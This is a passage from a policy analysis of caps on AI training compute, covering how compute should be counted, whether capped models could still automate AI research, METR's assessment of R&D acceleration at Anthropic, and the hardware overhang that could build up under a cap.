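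Under a growth cap, having student models inherit their teacher's status would help mainly when the teacher was trained before the cap or outside it. A rule could forbid developers from training students on models that exceed the current limit. That rule wouldn't cover a teacher trained within the limit, even though the student might benefit from far more compute than its own training used.

### What wider counts cost

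Pretraining compute is the easiest to measure, because pretraining is one large job that the developer plans in advance. But mid-training and continued pretraining also use next-token prediction, so a developer could reduce the counted total by ending the official pretraining run earlier and continuing the same training under another name.

An update count avoids that dispute but requires records across many jobs and sometimes several companies. It also counts harmless work, since any further training puts a model already at the cap over it. That includes a hospital's fine-tuning on medical records or a developer's training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A rule would therefore need an allowance for small changes. An allowance of one third would equal about seven and a half months of permitted growth at 1.58 times a year, so the rule should set a lower allowance or add up successive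 uses of it.

The generation count requires developers to record why a model produced each piece of text. For example, a company might later train on some of its customers' conversations, which its model would have generated anyway to answer those customers. Counting only the selected conversations would ignore the discarded ones, but counting every conversation the company searched could add an enormous amount of ordinary inference. The rule could count only text generated for training, but the total would then depend on the company's purpose.

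Spending more FLOP on generating training data does not guarantee better data. Wasteful filtering could use up much of the compute allowed under the cap while adding little capability, and a small specialist model might produce better text with less compute. Counting the compute used to generate data toward the cap discourages waste, but it also leaves less compute for safety work that uses model-written examples. Exempting safety data would require regulators to decide which examples qualify, since the same example can make a model both safer and more capable.

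A history count has all these problems and also needs other developers' records. A company that buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know how much compute went into training it. Web text has the same problem, because much of it now comes from chatbots. On a literal reading of Aguirre's definition, the count for a model trained on such text would include the compute of every chatbot that wrote some of it, except where people changed the text significantly, and someone would have to decide how much editing is significant.

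Small models could then have enormous totals. A customer-service model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have the frontier model's entire training compute included in its total. This makes sense for judging one student's origins, but adding the totals of six students with the same teacher would count the teacher's compute six times. Double counting can also happen within one model's history if two of its teachers learned from the same earlier model. Aguirre's graph includes each computation only once, but regulators could not remove the overlap if developers reported only their totals.

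The history count would also change how fast a capped developer could progress. Suppose each year's record model learns from the previous one and therefore inherits its total. If the cap grows by a factor g, the share of the new allowance left for new computation is

1 − 1/g

At g = 1.58, new computation can make up 37% of each year's total. Starting from a record of 5×10^26 FLOP, the developer could put about 2.9×10^26 FLOP of new computation into the first year's model, 4.6×10^26 into the second and 7.3×10^26 into the third. The new computation would not exceed the original record until the third year. A developer could avoid this setback by training from scratch on data no model had written, but it would give up distillation and synthetic data. An update count has the same effect only when the developer continues from last year's parameters.

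For a growth cap, the best compromise is probably to count the compute used to generate training data, including private rollouts and synthetic text but not ordinary customer inference. This covers the extra compute in RL without adding a frontier model's training compute to the total for every small model distilled from it. Distillation from outside or older teacher models would need a separate rule, perhaps based on New York's approach. Even then, the cap would miss better training methods and inference at deployment.

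### Thresholds as filters

Many defenders of compute thresholds do not expect them to capture every source of capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, and regulators can quantify it, measure it early and have outsiders verify it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluations. Ansari is more critical but also considers thresholds a useful first screen.

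A compute threshold used as a filter can tolerate mistakes because other checks follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities that would justify the extra duties. Under a cap, by contrast, a model that the count misses proceeds without further review, and a harmless model above the limit is illegal unless the rule provides an exemption.

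A cap also needs more accurate estimates than a review threshold does. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. An error of that size matters little for identifying models to review, but under the 1.58-fold cap, a run 30% above its reported size would gain almost seven months of growth. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining. This works well for a planned run, but at that stage nobody knows how many rollouts the developer will discard or which new teacher it will use. Including them in the count therefore weakens the early measurement that makes training compute attractive.

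Outside verification is also still largely hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes it examines rely on totals that developers report. None has an independent technical way to check those totals or to tell whether distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up the training has kept a model below the threshold.

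## Whether capped models could still automate AI research

Until recently, people had to find the better training methods that offset a cap. A developer at the cap can now also run many copies of its best permitted model to do AI research. The developer uses any useful methods they find in its next permitted run, which produces a better model from the same training FLOP, and that model then does better research. The copies' reasoning isn't included in any count of training compute, and their experiments are legal as long as each one stays below the cap.

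An uncapped rival would also have AI researchers, and they would be better. To keep up, the capped developer would need many capable AI researchers that were able to run plenty of experiments.

### How many AI researchers a fleet could run

For example, a developer might have one million H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a model with 100 billion active parameters.

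1. At 10% of peak speed, the chips perform 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^20 FLOP per second.
2. By the 2N rule, each token takes 2×10^11 FLOP, so the fleet produces 5×10^8 tokens a second.
3. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the fleet runs ten million copies.

Colossus 2 alone has more computing capacity than this fleet. But ten million copies is optimistic, because the chips would probably run out of memory first. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written to avoid recomputing them. If these take 100 kilobytes per token, although designs vary widely, an agent with 200,000 tokens of code, notes and test results in its context needs 20 gigabytes. If half of an H100's 80 gigabytes is free for contexts, each chip can hold two copies and the fleet can hold two million.

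Long contexts also slow each copy down. In a standard design, the chip rereads all the stored results for every new token. At 50 tokens a second, each copy requires reading a terabyte a second, and an H100 can read a little over three terabytes a second. With two copies per chip, the fleet would run at 2% of its peak speed, close to the 1% that Sardana and colleagues give for text generation. Shorter contexts or more compact storage would raise the number of copies again.

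Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also start from memory, because the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Using projected shipments for 2025 to 2027, they estimate that the resulting chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Working day and night, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These worldwide totals assume that no chips are set aside for training or experiments, and they don't account for the quality of the agents' work.

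The number of possible agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total speed of the chips at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's FLOP per second suggests. If both rates held for three years, the capacity to run agents would grow 97-fold and raw compute 18-fold.

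A cap would further increase the number of copies a developer could run, because it would keep models smaller. In year three of the earlier example, the permitted training run uses 31 times less compute than on the old trend. If parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, the capped model has about a sixth of the parameters, so the same chips can produce nearly six times as many tokens. The capped developer would therefore have more AI researchers than its uncapped rival, though each would be less able.

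Not all of these chips would be available for research, since customers want them too. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Yet developers are already giving their researchers far more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. That pace would produce a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it cannot last.

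### Research as labour and experiments

A researcher, human or AI, who proposes a change to a training method has to train a model to find out whether the change works. More researchers will speed up progress only if there is compute to test their ideas.

Whitfill and colleagues describe progress in training methods with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the factor by which better methods multiply training compute, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. The exponent β, which is positive, sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. (It has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As A rises, that rate falls unless E rises as well. In the long run, the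 two settle into a fixed relationship:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute stops growing, methods keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The equation does not include labour. Whitfill and colleagues chose this form partly because it is simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out by assumption any runaway progress driven by AI researchers. In an appendix, they replace E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α is its share. In that version, ten million AI researchers would contribute a great deal to progress if α is large.

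### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues use the first version to forecast the time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of all research compute, counting both training and experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

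The paper then applies OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that can do them with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows.

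The supporting evidence is limited. Under the model, a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage, whatever the methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a single slope for both explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the result decisive.

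The paper's scenario is also harsher than a cap on single runs, because both kinds of compute slow down together. To estimate the effect with the model, suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year and methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year, which is the paper's estimate. The logarithms of these growth rates add, so total progress is ln 5 + ln 3.5 = 2.86 a year.

| Case | Training compute | Methods | Total | Doubling time of the time horizon |
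|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 1.61 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 7 months |
| Cap on single runs, experiments keep growing | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 12 months |
| Training and experiments both slow to the cap's rate | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 25 months |

A cap that did not limit experiments would therefore cut the pace of progress to about 60% of the old trend. If experiments slowed as much as training, the pace would fall to 28%. Neither estimate includes any gain from AI systems doing research.

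### How much research compute the cap would reach

Experiments would probably keep growing, because final training runs take only a small share of research compute. In company accounts and their own estimates, Denain and Wu found these shares of spending:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
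| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Nearly all of this would be legal under a cap on the largest run. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

A developer could add only a little to its experiments by moving compute out of its final runs. By the same figures, if OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 budget for final runs on experiments, its spending on experiments would have risen by 11%. Most of the growth in experiments would have to come from new chips.

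### The software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that labour could matter far more. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research that a person can do remotely. Soon after such systems exist, a developer could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. These systems would improve AI software, which includes architectures, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software again.

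Diminishing returns work against this loop, since researchers find the easiest improvements first. To see which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has had to grow to sustain that improvement. In one of their examples, the compute needed to run image-recognition systems at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If that holds after automation, progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, and far better systems could follow within months. They call this a software intelligence explosion and warn that it would quickly make measures based on computing power out of date for the leading developers.

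The version of the research equation that includes labour shows where they differ from Whitfill and colleagues. Suppose AI does all the research and useful labour L rises in proportion to A, while the number of chips stays constant. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the ratio λ/β and on what happens to experiments.

| Assumption about experiments | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Research needs only labour | λ/β is above 1 |
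| Research needs both, and better methods make experiments cheaper in proportion | λ/β is above 1 |
| Research needs both, and the supply of experiments is fixed | λ/β is above 1/α |
| Research needs only experiments, and their supply is fixed | never |

Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a labour share α of 0.55, which makes the third threshold 1.82. The data on past progress are too uncertain to show whether the true ratio is above that. Whitfill and colleagues show that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. If methods improved 3.5-fold a year over the same period, λ/β exceeds 1.82 only if research labour grew by less than about a third a year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the highest of the main estimates from benchmark scores, labour could have more than doubled each year and the ratio would still exceed 1.82.

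Eth and Davidson treat the supply of experiments as one of two main obstacles. They reply that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. That moves the problem from the table's third row to its second. The reply works well for experiments that test whether a model can reach a certain level of ability, since better methods reach it with fewer FLOP. It works less well for experiments on methods whose benefit depends on training scale, because a test at 1% of the permitted run takes the same number of FLOP however good the methods have become.

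The other obstacle is that training each new generation of models can take months. A cap would shorten this delay, because the compute allowed for a training run would grow more slowly than the developer's supply of chips. The developer could then spread each run over more chips and finish sooner, at least until communication between the chips limits the speedup.

Eth and Davidson also assume that hardware stays constant, to test their argument in the hardest case. A cap on single training runs would still let total hardware grow. The fleet in the example grows 27-fold in three years, which adds AI researchers and experiments even if no intelligence explosion occurs.

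In July 2025, before much evidence was available, experts at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some regarded AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, still concluded that the possibility of such an acceleration justified preparation.

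### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

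- Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9.
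- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is encouraging for a developer under a cap, but it does not show how progress would respond to the slower growth that a cap would impose.

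Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, so less than half of the acceleration comes from AI. If a developer could not run more experiments, the formula implies that AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute, which a cap on single training runs would barely limit.

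Anthropic's researchers may already be near that figure. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Taken at face value, a fourfold gain in labour at constant compute would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026) estimates from the code figures that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

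Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this but regrets that the analysis behind it was redacted. That analysis is the most serious omission for judging a cap, because the effect of automated researchers depends on whether experiments hold them back.

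METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy has another threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that this threshold applies when progress is, or should soon be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said it had crossed it, based on what it expects from future models.

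### Whether a capped model would be good enough

A cap that starts at the current record for training compute would not take away the help developers already get from AI, because they could keep using their existing models, including those behind Anthropic's acceleration. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which sets far lower limits, would let owners keep running most models trained before it. A capped developer would therefore start with roughly the AI models that help with research today, and it would run more copies of them as its fleet of chips grew.

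Today's models cannot yet fully replace people. METR found that AI could not on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also getting better at this kind of work, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

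How long the remaining gap would last under a cap depends on how quickly methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the run permitted in year three would be equivalent to about 5×10^28 FLOP with today's methods, roughly 100 times the starting record. If full automation needs a model of that quality, the cap would delay it by about a year and a quarter compared with an uncapped developer, whose effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. If it needs effective compute 10,000 times the starting record, the delay would be about two and a half years.

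More copies of a model can only partly replace a better model. Running many copies on a research problem is a way of making repeated attempts, and each attempt has to be checked by experiment. Suppose a developer uses half of its million chips to run one million AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. At 40% of peak speed, the chips used for experiments perform about 1.2×10^26 FLOP a week. Each researcher's weekly share is 1.2×10^20 FLOP, enough to train a model with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. If an idea needs a test at 1% of the starting record, the million researchers together can run only 24 such tests a week.

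A million AI researchers could therefore try a huge number of small ideas, such as data filters, training tasks or faster software for running models. Many of these need little compute to test. For ideas that need large tests, the developer would gain more from a few researchers with good judgement about which 24 tests to run. A weaker model would probably fall furthest short in that kind of judgement.

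### Confirming results near the frontier

Tests on small models can mislead because a method's advantage can change with scale. The advantage of the new optimisers shrank as models grew, while the Transformer's advantage over older networks increased. If AI researchers could only test ideas in small models, they would adopt some methods that fail in the record-size training run and discard others that would have worked.

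A cap makes this less of a problem for methods that developers will use below it. In the earlier example, the year-three record run under the cap takes 3% of the fleet's yearly output. Ten test runs of the same size would take 30%, and a rule that limits only the size of each run would allow all of them. On the old trend, a single record run would have taken 93%, leaving almost nothing for full-size tests. The capped developer could test its most promising methods at the scale where it meant to use them.

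Automated research under the cap could not test methods that work only above it, and AI researchers would have no lawful way to find out which of their ideas were among them. They could extrapolate from a series of permitted runs, as developers already do to predict a model's loss, but extrapolation works best for gradual trends. A method that showed no benefit at any permitted size would probably go unnoticed until the cap had risen far enough to reveal it.

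## Chips that accumulate while training is capped

Longer reasoning, RL rollouts, synthetic data and AI systems that do research all need chips, so a developer that relies on them will keep adding hardware while its largest training runs grow slowly. If the cap ended, or the developer's country left it, the developer could use much of that hardware for a far larger run. Researchers call this capacity a hardware overhang.

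### The size of the possible jump

The overhang ratio compares the largest run that existing chips could complete in a set time with the largest run that the cap allows:

overhang ratio = training FLOP the fleet can do in the set time / C_max

At a ratio of 10, a developer could train with ten times the permitted compute as soon as the cap was lifted. If the fleet grows by a factor of h each year and the cap by a factor of g, the ratio grows by a factor of h/g, so it stays constant only when the cap rises as fast as the fleet. In the running example, h is 3 and g is 1.58, so the ratio grows 1.9-fold a year.

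The time in the table is three months. The fourth column again assumes that the record run at the start used a fifth of the fleet's yearly output.

| Years under the cap | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Three months of the whole fleet (FLOP) | Overhang ratio | Ratio if the start is OpenAI's 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 6×10^26 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 3 | 2×10^27 | 1.7×10^28 | 8.5 | 100 |
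| 5 | 5×10^27 | 1.5×10^29 | 30 | 370 |

If the cap ended in year three, training compute could rise 8.5-fold within three months, an increase that took about 16 months under the old trend. If it ended in year five, compute could rise 30-fold, which took about two years under the old trend.

The last column starts from the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run 15 times in three months at the same efficiency. If the largest training run to date actually used closer to 10^27 FLOP, every figure in the column halves. The starting ratio is large because developers use most of their chips for customers and experiments, not because of the cap. On the old trend, training runs grew faster than chip fleets, so the ratio would have fallen from 15 to about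 3 by year three, whereas under the cap it rises to 100.

A country that left the cap could combine the chips of many companies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at around 11%, measured by electrical power. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 1.8 million, roughly the size of OpenAI's fleet. The true figure is lower if Chinese chips do less work per watt.

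### How fast fleets are growing

OpenAI reports that the power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 and divided it roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

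The world's stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. The five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest likely served smaller developers, cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

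The assumption that computing power triples every year for five years may be too high. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* reports a target that implies electrical power growing only 1.7-fold a year. If computing power per watt keeps improving by about a third a year, as it did across OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025, the fleet's computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year. The overhang ratio in year five would then be about 8 instead of 30.

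Construction also takes longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new factory for cutting-edge chips takes four to five.

### How substitutes add to the overhang

Customers pay for many of these chips, so Anthropic and OpenAI could justify spending on chips for inference even without a training cap. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

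A cap could increase demand for inference chips. No developer could afford the 31-fold increase in inference compute needed to match the uncapped model for every user in year three, but a smaller increase would still add chips that could later train a model. Rollouts, synthetic data and automated research also add such chips.

Other substitutes add much less to the stock of chips. Expert-written data and better training methods raise capability without requiring more chips, except for the experiments needed to test them. Smaller models use fewer chips per task, although lower prices may lead customers to use them more. A cap that pushed developers towards data and methods would therefore leave a smaller overhang than one that pushed them towards inference.

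### Turning inference chips to training

The ratios in the table apply only if every chip can join one training run. Chips in a large run have to exchange parameter changes after every batch, which takes very fast connections. A fleet built for inference may lack those connections, or its chips may be scattered over many sites, because copies of a model that answer customers can run on small, separate groups of chips.

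Some hardware may not be able to train models. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the AI 2040 scenario, suggests building chips with a model's parameters fixed in the hardware. Such a chip could run that model but not train another.

Contracts also commit chips to customers. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include outside companies. A developer that took chips from paying users would lose revenue just as it began its most expensive run.

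If half of the fleet stays with customers and half of the remainder lacks fast enough connections, only a quarter of the chips can join the run. This cuts the overhang ratio to a quarter of its size, or about 2 in year three and 8 in year five. Because the ratio grows 1.9-fold a year, growth offsets this reduction in a little over two years.

Reinforcement learning makes conversion easier. Generating rollouts used most of the GPUs in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and it does not require the whole fleet to act as one machine. A developer could reserve its best-connected chips for parameter updates and generate rollouts on the others. Epoch AI also expects that, even if purchases slowed, developers could keep training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by moving existing compute into training.

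Regulators could make conversion harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists hardware changes that would enforce a FLOP ceiling, limit the connections between chips or fix which chips can work together. It acknowledges that not all of these are ready to deploy. To hinder conversion, they would also have to keep working after the agreement collapsed, when the chips' owner would have a strong reason to remove them.

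### Unused algorithms and stored data

Like chips, methods and data can accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how this could happen under AI 2040's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI software progress while continuing to build data centres. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once.

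Under a cap on raw training FLOP, fewer unused methods would accumulate, because developers could use each improvement in their next permitted run. The exception is a method that works well only in larger runs. If its advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did in small experiments, a 30-fold jump in training FLOP in year five would increase effective compute about 120-fold.

Developers can easily stockpile data because storing text takes little hardware. A compute-optimal run with 30 times the compute needs about five and a half times as many tokens, and a developer could spend years generating and filtering them with spare chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts generating data in advance among the biggest pitfalls of a pause that lets companies use their compute only to serve customers.

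Accumulated chips, algorithms and datasets call for different controls. Inspectors can count chips, and an owner needs years to replace them, but anyone with access to an algorithm or dataset can copy it quickly.

### Whether an overhang defeats the cap

Critics of the 0.2 OOM proposal argued that a limit growing more slowly than hardware improves would leave a constant large overhang, which somebody would eventually exploit. They wanted the limit to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, the roughly two-year doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The proposal already meets that standard, since its limit doubles every 18 months. This growth is also slightly faster than the 49% yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar.

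The overhang in the example grows because spending on chips grows too. To keep the overhang from growing, the cap would have to triple each year along with the fleet. That would give up most of the slowdown, because the permitted run in year three would be only 4.6 times smaller than on the old trend, instead of 31 times.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people use the word "overhang" to support different claims, such as that a pause would do more harm than good, or only that it would help less than it first appears. Some of the numbers in the debate are also too high. A commenter on the essay calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming three chip generations that each brought a fourfold gain. If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

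Defenders of a cap reply that it would reduce investment in chips. That would matter a great deal if it happened. If spending on new chips stopped growing when the cap began, after a year in which the fleet had tripled, and no chips wore out, the overhang ratio would level off at about 1.8. Better performance per dollar would still enlarge the fleet 5.7-fold in three years and 14-fold in five.

A cap's direct effect on spending looks much smaller. Final training runs used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, if they took about a tenth of its research compute, as they did of its research compute spending in 2024. A cap would mainly remove the future demand that much larger runs would otherwise have created. A stall in spending would need another cause, such as disappointing revenue. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 but sees no guarantee of rapid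 growth afterwards, so a stall is possible.

A second reply is that delay has value even if a jump in training compute follows. If the cap ended in year three, a three-month run would reach 1.7×10^28 FLOP after three and a quarter years. The old trend would have reached that level after about 2.2 years. The cap would have delayed models of that size by about a year and kept models smaller until then.

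Whether the delay reduces danger depends on what makes AI development dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the developer moves through the later, more dangerous capability levels faster once it resumes. In the model's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the developer spends the pause operating a more dangerous model.

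That result assumes the danger of each advance depends on its size, not its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, the harm from the catch-up could outweigh the benefit. Nobody has measured this relationship, and it matters more to the argument than the exact size of the overhang.

A third reply is that engineers cannot simply make a run many times larger. Epoch AI notes that scaling in steps lets developers see how well an algorithm works before they commit much more compute to it. However, the old trend already involved fivefold increases each year, so an 8.5-fold jump in year three would not be far outside developers' experience, though a 30-fold jump in year five would be. History offers little guidance, because AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no precedents.

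More hardware would also speed up research, though less than proportionally. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would compress a year of progress into about two weeks. Gan instead assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the same year of progress would take about five weeks.

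*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the effect on enforcement by modeling a complete pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind, and if it secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. Compute doubles every six months, so the follower would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. The 16-fold increase in compute over two years roughly halves the time the leader has to respond.

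When countries have less time to respond, deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs. Under a growth cap, the response time would shrink more slowly because the permitted frontier keeps advancing.

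There is therefore a strong case that a cap achieves less than its effect on training runs suggests if it ends abruptly. The case that such a cap would be worse than no cap depends mainly on whether speed itself is dangerous. Even *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which takes the overhang very seriously, gives one author's guesses as a 50% chance of a great future after ten years of harsh compute caps and a 20% chance without a slowdown.

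### Gradual release

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. The cap could expire on a fixed date, end when a condition written into the rule is met, or be repealed after losing political support. Lawmakers can plan for the first two by raising the cap in steps.

Such a schedule would take years. If the allowance began growing fivefold a year in year three while the fleet continued to triple annually, the overhang ratio would take almost four years to fall from 8.5 to its starting value of 1.25. If the fivefold growth began in year five instead, returning to 1.25 would take more than six years. A faster schedule would shorten this period by allowing larger yearly jumps.

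A rule could also limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, compute quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Extra hardware therefore need not speed up progress as long as the rule holds. But a party that leaves the agreement is no longer bound by its release schedule.

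### Limits on the stock of chips

A limit on the total number of chips would still matter after the training cap collapsed, because chips take time to build. If the permitted stock of computing power grew 1.58-fold a year, the same rate the cap allows for training compute, the overhang ratio would stay at 1.25. The limit would also restrict inference, rollouts and automated research, which a training cap does not cover.

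Forethought leans towards a stricter version, at least at first, which would ban new AI chips and chip factories while allowing slow progress in software. Its main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments can allow more data centres later but would struggle to remove valuable ones that already exist. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could often provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by themselves.

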